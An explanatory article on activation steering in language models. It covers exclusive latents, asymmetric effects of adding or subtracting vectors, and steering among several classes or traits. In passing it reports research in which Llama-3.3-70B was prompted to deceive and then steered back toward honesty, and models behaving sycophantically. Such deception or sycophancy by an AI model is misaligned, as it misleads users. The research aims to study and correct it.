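The values of a categorical variable exclude each other, so their latents should never be active on the same token. But most latents are rare, and two rare latents may never coincide in a sample even if they are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated latents are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens, so that they coincide on about one token in a million. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, there is a 90 percent chance that they never coincide. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about three million tokens. A dictionary of 32,768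 such latents has about 537 million pairs, and about 27 million of them would never coincide even in the larger sample.

A lack of overlap is much more informative for common latents than for rare ones. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 20 percent of tokens should coincide about 4,000 times in 100,000 tokens, so finding no overlap would be strong evidence that they exclude each other. For rare latents, it helps to sample texts in which the variable applies. If 10,000 tokens name a day of the week and each of two latents is active on a seventh of them, chance would produce about 200 overlaps. The researcher should select these tokens with a word list or a probe, because selecting tokens on which at least one of the latents is active would make even unrelated latents appear negatively correlated.

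Latents that never fire together aren't necessarily values of one variable in any useful sense. For example, the latents for an apostrophe and the word "volcano" never fire together, simply because a token can't be both. The dictionary can also create exclusion that isn't in the data. After absorption, the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on the word "short", so it never fires together with the "short" latent, even though "short" starts with S.

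Negative cosines are no better evidence that classes are exclusive. Cao and colleagues trained a softmax probe to tell legal Othello moves from three kinds of illegal move. The directions for the three illegal kinds all had negative cosines with one another, and the paper's explanation is that a move can't be of two kinds at once. But they had first subtracted the average of the four class directions, which by itself makes the cosines among all four average −1/3 if the resulting vectors are equally long.

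A stricter test also requires the group to cover every case, with exactly one latent active wherever the variable applies. Each square in Othello is mine, yours or empty, so a complete group for one square would have exactly one active latent at every position. A good dictionary could still fail this test if the square is empty more than half the time, because the offset may already represent "empty" and the group would then have latents only for "mine" and "yours".

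## Does steering with a minus sign produce the opposite?

Steering with +*v* and −*v* moves an activation the same distance in opposite directions. If *v* points from negative to positive sentiment, one might expect −*v* to make a neutral reply as negative as +*v* makes it positive.

The expectation that subtracting *v* produces the opposite of adding it rests on three assumptions. The activation has to start between the two classes, about equally far from both. Both classes have to lie on one line through that starting point, or −*v* will lead away from the first class without reaching the second. The later layers also have to respond to *v* and −*v* with equal and opposite effects, which they don't always do. In the experiments with signed latents, for example, pushing the activation either way along a random direction degraded the predictions similarly.

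### When the neutral point is off-centre

Suppose that activations along a unit direction *d* average 2 for negative text, 3 for neutral text and 10 for positive text. Adding 4 to neutral text gives 7, which is 3 short of the positive average. Subtracting 4 gives −1, which is 3 past the negative average and may be unlike anything the model normally computes. Adding 7 would reach the positive average, but subtracting 7 would give −4.

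An affine correction fixes this by choosing the final value instead of the step. For a target *t*, it computes

h′ = h + (t − d·h)d

Steering can mean moving a probe's value to a chosen target. For neutral text with a probe value of 3, a target of 10 adds 7 and a target of 2 subtracts 1. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) defines steering this way, with a change from male to female as its running example. It also proves that a method it calls dual steering reaches the target with the least effect on outputs unrelated to the concept.

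One can also swap the two classes by reflecting each activation across their midpoint *m*:

h′ = h + 2(m − d·h)d

With *m* = 6, this reflection turns 10 into 2 and 2 into 10. *MidSteer* describes a simpler reflection with *m* = 0, which replaces a concept with "the representation of its absence". That reflection turns 10 into −10, far beyond the negative class at 2. It swaps the classes only if zero lies halfway between them.

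A fixed step can still be the right choice when the starting class is known. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that adding the mean of class B minus the mean of class A to every member of class A gives A the same mean as B with the smallest squared change. Here, that means adding 8 along *d* to the activations of negative text. The step preserves differences within the class, whereas a fixed target gives every activation the same value along *d*. But the same step would overshoot for neutral text, and by much more for positive text.

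Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a fixed step with two corrections that act only on tokens below a probe's boundary. One moves such a token to a target value, and the other reflects it across the boundary. With a boundary of 6 and a target of 10, the three methods would have these results:

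| Starting value | Fixed step of 8 | Target of 10 | Reflection at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 13.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to tell Llama-3.3-70B to deceive or be dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. All three methods worked, with honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, but their side effects differed more. At the settings chosen for each method, the fixed step lowered performance on all three tests of general ability, while reflection preserved it best.

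The target method also preserved ability, except when steering Llama towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues attribute this exception to the position of ordinary text that was neither honest nor dishonest. It fell below or around the boundary, so the target method moved many neutral tokens all the way to the honest side. Reflection hardly changes a token near the boundary, as the second row of the table shows. These corrections push only towards honesty, so the experiment doesn't test the opposite push.

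### Inputs that respond in reverse

Even when a vector works on average, it can have the wrong effect on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's character or opinions. For each dataset, they computed the difference in mean activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. They added this vector to the model's activations with seven multipliers from −1.5 to +1.5 and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They defined steerability as the slope of the line that best fits the logit difference against the multiplier.

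If an input has a negative slope, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely and subtracting it makes the behaviour more likely. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable, and in several datasets they made up almost half of all inputs.

Some inputs respond in reverse partly because a steering vector can also favour one form of answer. The researchers had balanced the data so that "Yes" and "No", or "A" and "B", stood for the behaviour equally often, but the vectors still often worked better with one form than with the other. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 1 because of the behaviour, and also favours "Yes" over "No" by 2. The logit difference then rises by 3 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and falls by 1 when "No" does. The average effect is +1, but half of the inputs respond in reverse. The form of the answer explained much of the variation in some datasets,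 but most of it remained unexplained in others.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found something similar on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding the vector moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

A figure of 50 percent doesn't mean that the vector has the wrong sign. Reversing the vector wouldn't help, just as reversing the predictions of a probe that is 50 percent accurate wouldn't make it more accurate.

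### Which concepts can be steered?

Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples point in similar directions and the two classes are well separated along the vector. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

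Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets on character, truthfulness and safety knowledge. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of class + plus total variance of class −)

If the class means are 4 apart and each class has a total variance of 16, the ratio is 16/32, or 0.5. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. It was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets or between layers.

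To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known feature and many distracting ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means matched the feature's true direction, but a correlation of only −0.33 with the number of active distracting features. So a concept seems easy to steer when the examples give a good estimate of its direction, which depends on the examples as well as on the model. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models they tested. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their results are correlations and cover only multiple-choice answers.

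The slope used in both studies can't show whether adding and subtracting the vector have equally large effects. If multipliers of −1, 0 and +1 give logit differences of −3, 0 and 3, the slope is 3. The slope is also 3 if they give 0, 0 and 6, where subtracting the vector has no effect.

### Plus and minus compared

Personality traits allow a more direct comparison. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions. They used persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to reveal it. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for replies that show the trait and those for replies that suppress it.

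Feng and colleagues made a separate vector for each end of each dimension. The table gives another model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how strongly the steered replies showed the trait named in the first column.

| Trait and vector | −1 | Unsteered | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
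| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |

Adding the "calm" vector raises the score by 0.5 points, while subtracting it lowers the score by 41.3. For "nervous", adding has a much larger effect than subtracting. Much of this asymmetry comes from the model's starting scores, because "calm" starts at 96, with almost no room to rise, and "nervous" starts at 13, with little room to fall. But "outgoing" starts near the middle of the scale, and adding its vector still changes the score by 39.6 points, while subtracting it changes the score by 22.2.

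A symmetric response to steering can look asymmetric when measured on a bounded scale such as probability. Suppose a model gives an answer with 90 percent probability, and steering changes the log-odds by +2 or −2. The probability rises 8.5 points to 98.5 percent or falls 35 points to 55 percent. Comparisons of plus and minus steering should therefore use log-odds where possible.

Some behaviours have a hard limit on one side. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) built a vector from pairs of wordy and terse answers and used it to change how long four models reasoned. Steering toward wordiness gradually lengthened the reasoning until the models ran on without stopping. Steering toward terseness shortened it by only 12 to 30 percent, depending on the model, before failing abruptly. In most of these failures, the model ended its answer immediately, leaving an empty reply.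 The study used only about ten prompts per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a model clearly can't keep shortening its reasoning as it can keep lengthening it.

Steering in both directions can work when the model has only two answers to choose from. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), one set of vectors moved a model's choices step by step from one extreme of a trait to the other. Whether this works can also depend on the prompt. When the system prompt described an extroverted character, steering had no visible effect in either direction at any strength.

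### Removing a trait without adding its opposite

Subtracting the "calm" vector lowers the rating for calm to 54.8. But a reply can be less calm because it is nervous, angry or incoherent, and we can't tell which from this rating alone.

The effect of subtracting a steering vector should depend on the examples used for the negative class. For the trait "consistent", Feng and colleagues' negative prompts asked for innovative and unconventional answers, so subtracting the vector should push the model towards such answers. Subtracting "solitary" also seems to push towards "outgoing", since "outgoing minus solitary" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone. Even so, their system for adjusting a character during a conversation uses only positive multiples. For example, it makes a model less outgoing by adding the "solitary" vector.

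Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, has no such obvious opposite. A model that stops doing this might judge each claim on its merits, or it might contradict everything the user says. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) subtracted a sycophancy vector from Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B while the models answered questions about philosophy. In Gemma, this lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points, from about 60 percent.

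They then gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. It still answered all 16 correctly with the sycophancy vector subtracted, so it had not started contradicting everything. This is what one would expect from removing a one-sided trait. The test is small, though, and an AI reviewer graded the answers afterwards.

Kelkar and colleagues also tried vectors for roles, each computed as the average for a role minus the average for the default assistant. In Gemma, steering towards a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator raised them by only 0.03 on average, so the two groups had very unequal effects even though their names suggest opposites. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from these roles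 that reduced it.

A fall in a trait is also weaker evidence than a rise, because almost any disturbance can weaken a behaviour. In Qwen, random vectors of the same size as the sycophancy vector lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.10 on average. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels reduced sycophancy in 8 of 10 comparisons, whereas the real vector greatly increased it at the same strength. Researchers who see a trait decline after subtracting a vector should therefore compare that decline with the effect of random vectors.

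Steering can also suppress a behavior without producing a useful alternative. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an AI agent along five traits. For two of them, persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering suppressed the agent's habit of asking the user but did not lead it to do anything else.

Subtraction can also remove more than the trait. *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracts personality vectors from a model's weights rather than its activations. As intended, subtracting the vector for a high level of a trait lowered the trait's score, and subtracting the vector for a low level raised it. But the replies also began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". According to the paper, this happens because all the vectors share a component for ordinary conversation, which subtraction removes along with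 the trait.

### Steering among several classes

With more than two classes, "not A" could mean any of the others. Suppose the average activations for English, French and German text lie at the corners of a triangle, and a softmax probe scores each language by the dot product of the activation with that language's average. The table starts from the English average, at (2, 0).

| Change | Result | English | French | German |
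|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Subtract 1.5 times the English vector | (−1, 0) | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Add French minus English | (−1, 1.73) | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

Subtracting the English direction removes English but leaves French and German equally likely. In a real model, the prompt or a slight difference in the geometry would determine which one the model produces. Something similar may explain why pushing models away from the default Assistant produced human characters in one model and nonhuman ones in another. Adding the mean activation for French minus the mean for English steers the model toward French specifically.

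The difference vector works only if the text starts out as English. Added to average German text at (−1, −1.73), it gives (−4, 0), which is outside the triangle and equally far from French and German. To reach French from any language, one can set both coordinates at once:

h′ = h + P(μ_French − h)

Here *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the plane of the triangle. This is the affine correction again, with a target point instead of a target value. It leaves everything outside the plane unchanged, but it removes any differences within the plane between French texts.

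In the clearest experiment of this kind so far, Nanda and colleagues changed a square in the Othello model by adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". A language model's classes are less clear-cut, so success on a board game doesn't show that the same method would cleanly switch a reply between languages.

Experiments with several character traits address a different problem, because a reply can be both outgoing and compassionate. Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at a multiple of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector:

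| Multiple of "compassionate" | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| +1 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| +2 | 86.1 | 98.4 |

Agreeableness changes by 13 points in total and extraversion by about 2, so one can adjust these two traits almost separately. Not every pair of vectors is approximately orthogonal, although Feng and colleagues describe them that way. The cosine is 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" and 0.60 between those for "nervous" and "careless". Adding twice the "nervous" vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. General knowledge changed little when the system chose the steering strengths, but it chose strengths near zero on those questions, so we can't learn much from this result about the damage stronger steering might do.

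*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) handles overlapping vectors by giving each attribute its own coordinate. Suppose two attributes have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second, so it equals (2.6, 0.8). A dot product with the first direction gives 2.6, because it also includes part of the second attribute. Solving for both amounts together gives the correct amounts, 2 and 1. Setting the first to 0 and rebuilding the activation then gives (0.6, 0.8), which leaves the second attribute unchanged.

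This method needs linearly independent directions, but the centred vectors for K exclusive classes sum to zero, so the method has to leave one out. Separate coordinates also don't keep the classes exclusive, since "French" and "German" can both be set to their full values.

Some combinations of traits may be impossible to produce by adding their vectors. Under certain assumptions, *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if the directions for two traits point partly in opposite ways, adding any multiple of the second trait's vector to the first's will fail to express both traits well. If the directions are at right angles, a large enough negative multiple suppresses the second trait and preserves the first. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a new direction for each combination of traits instead of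 adding vectors. This requires far more directions when there are many traits, but each one comes from examples of the desired combination.
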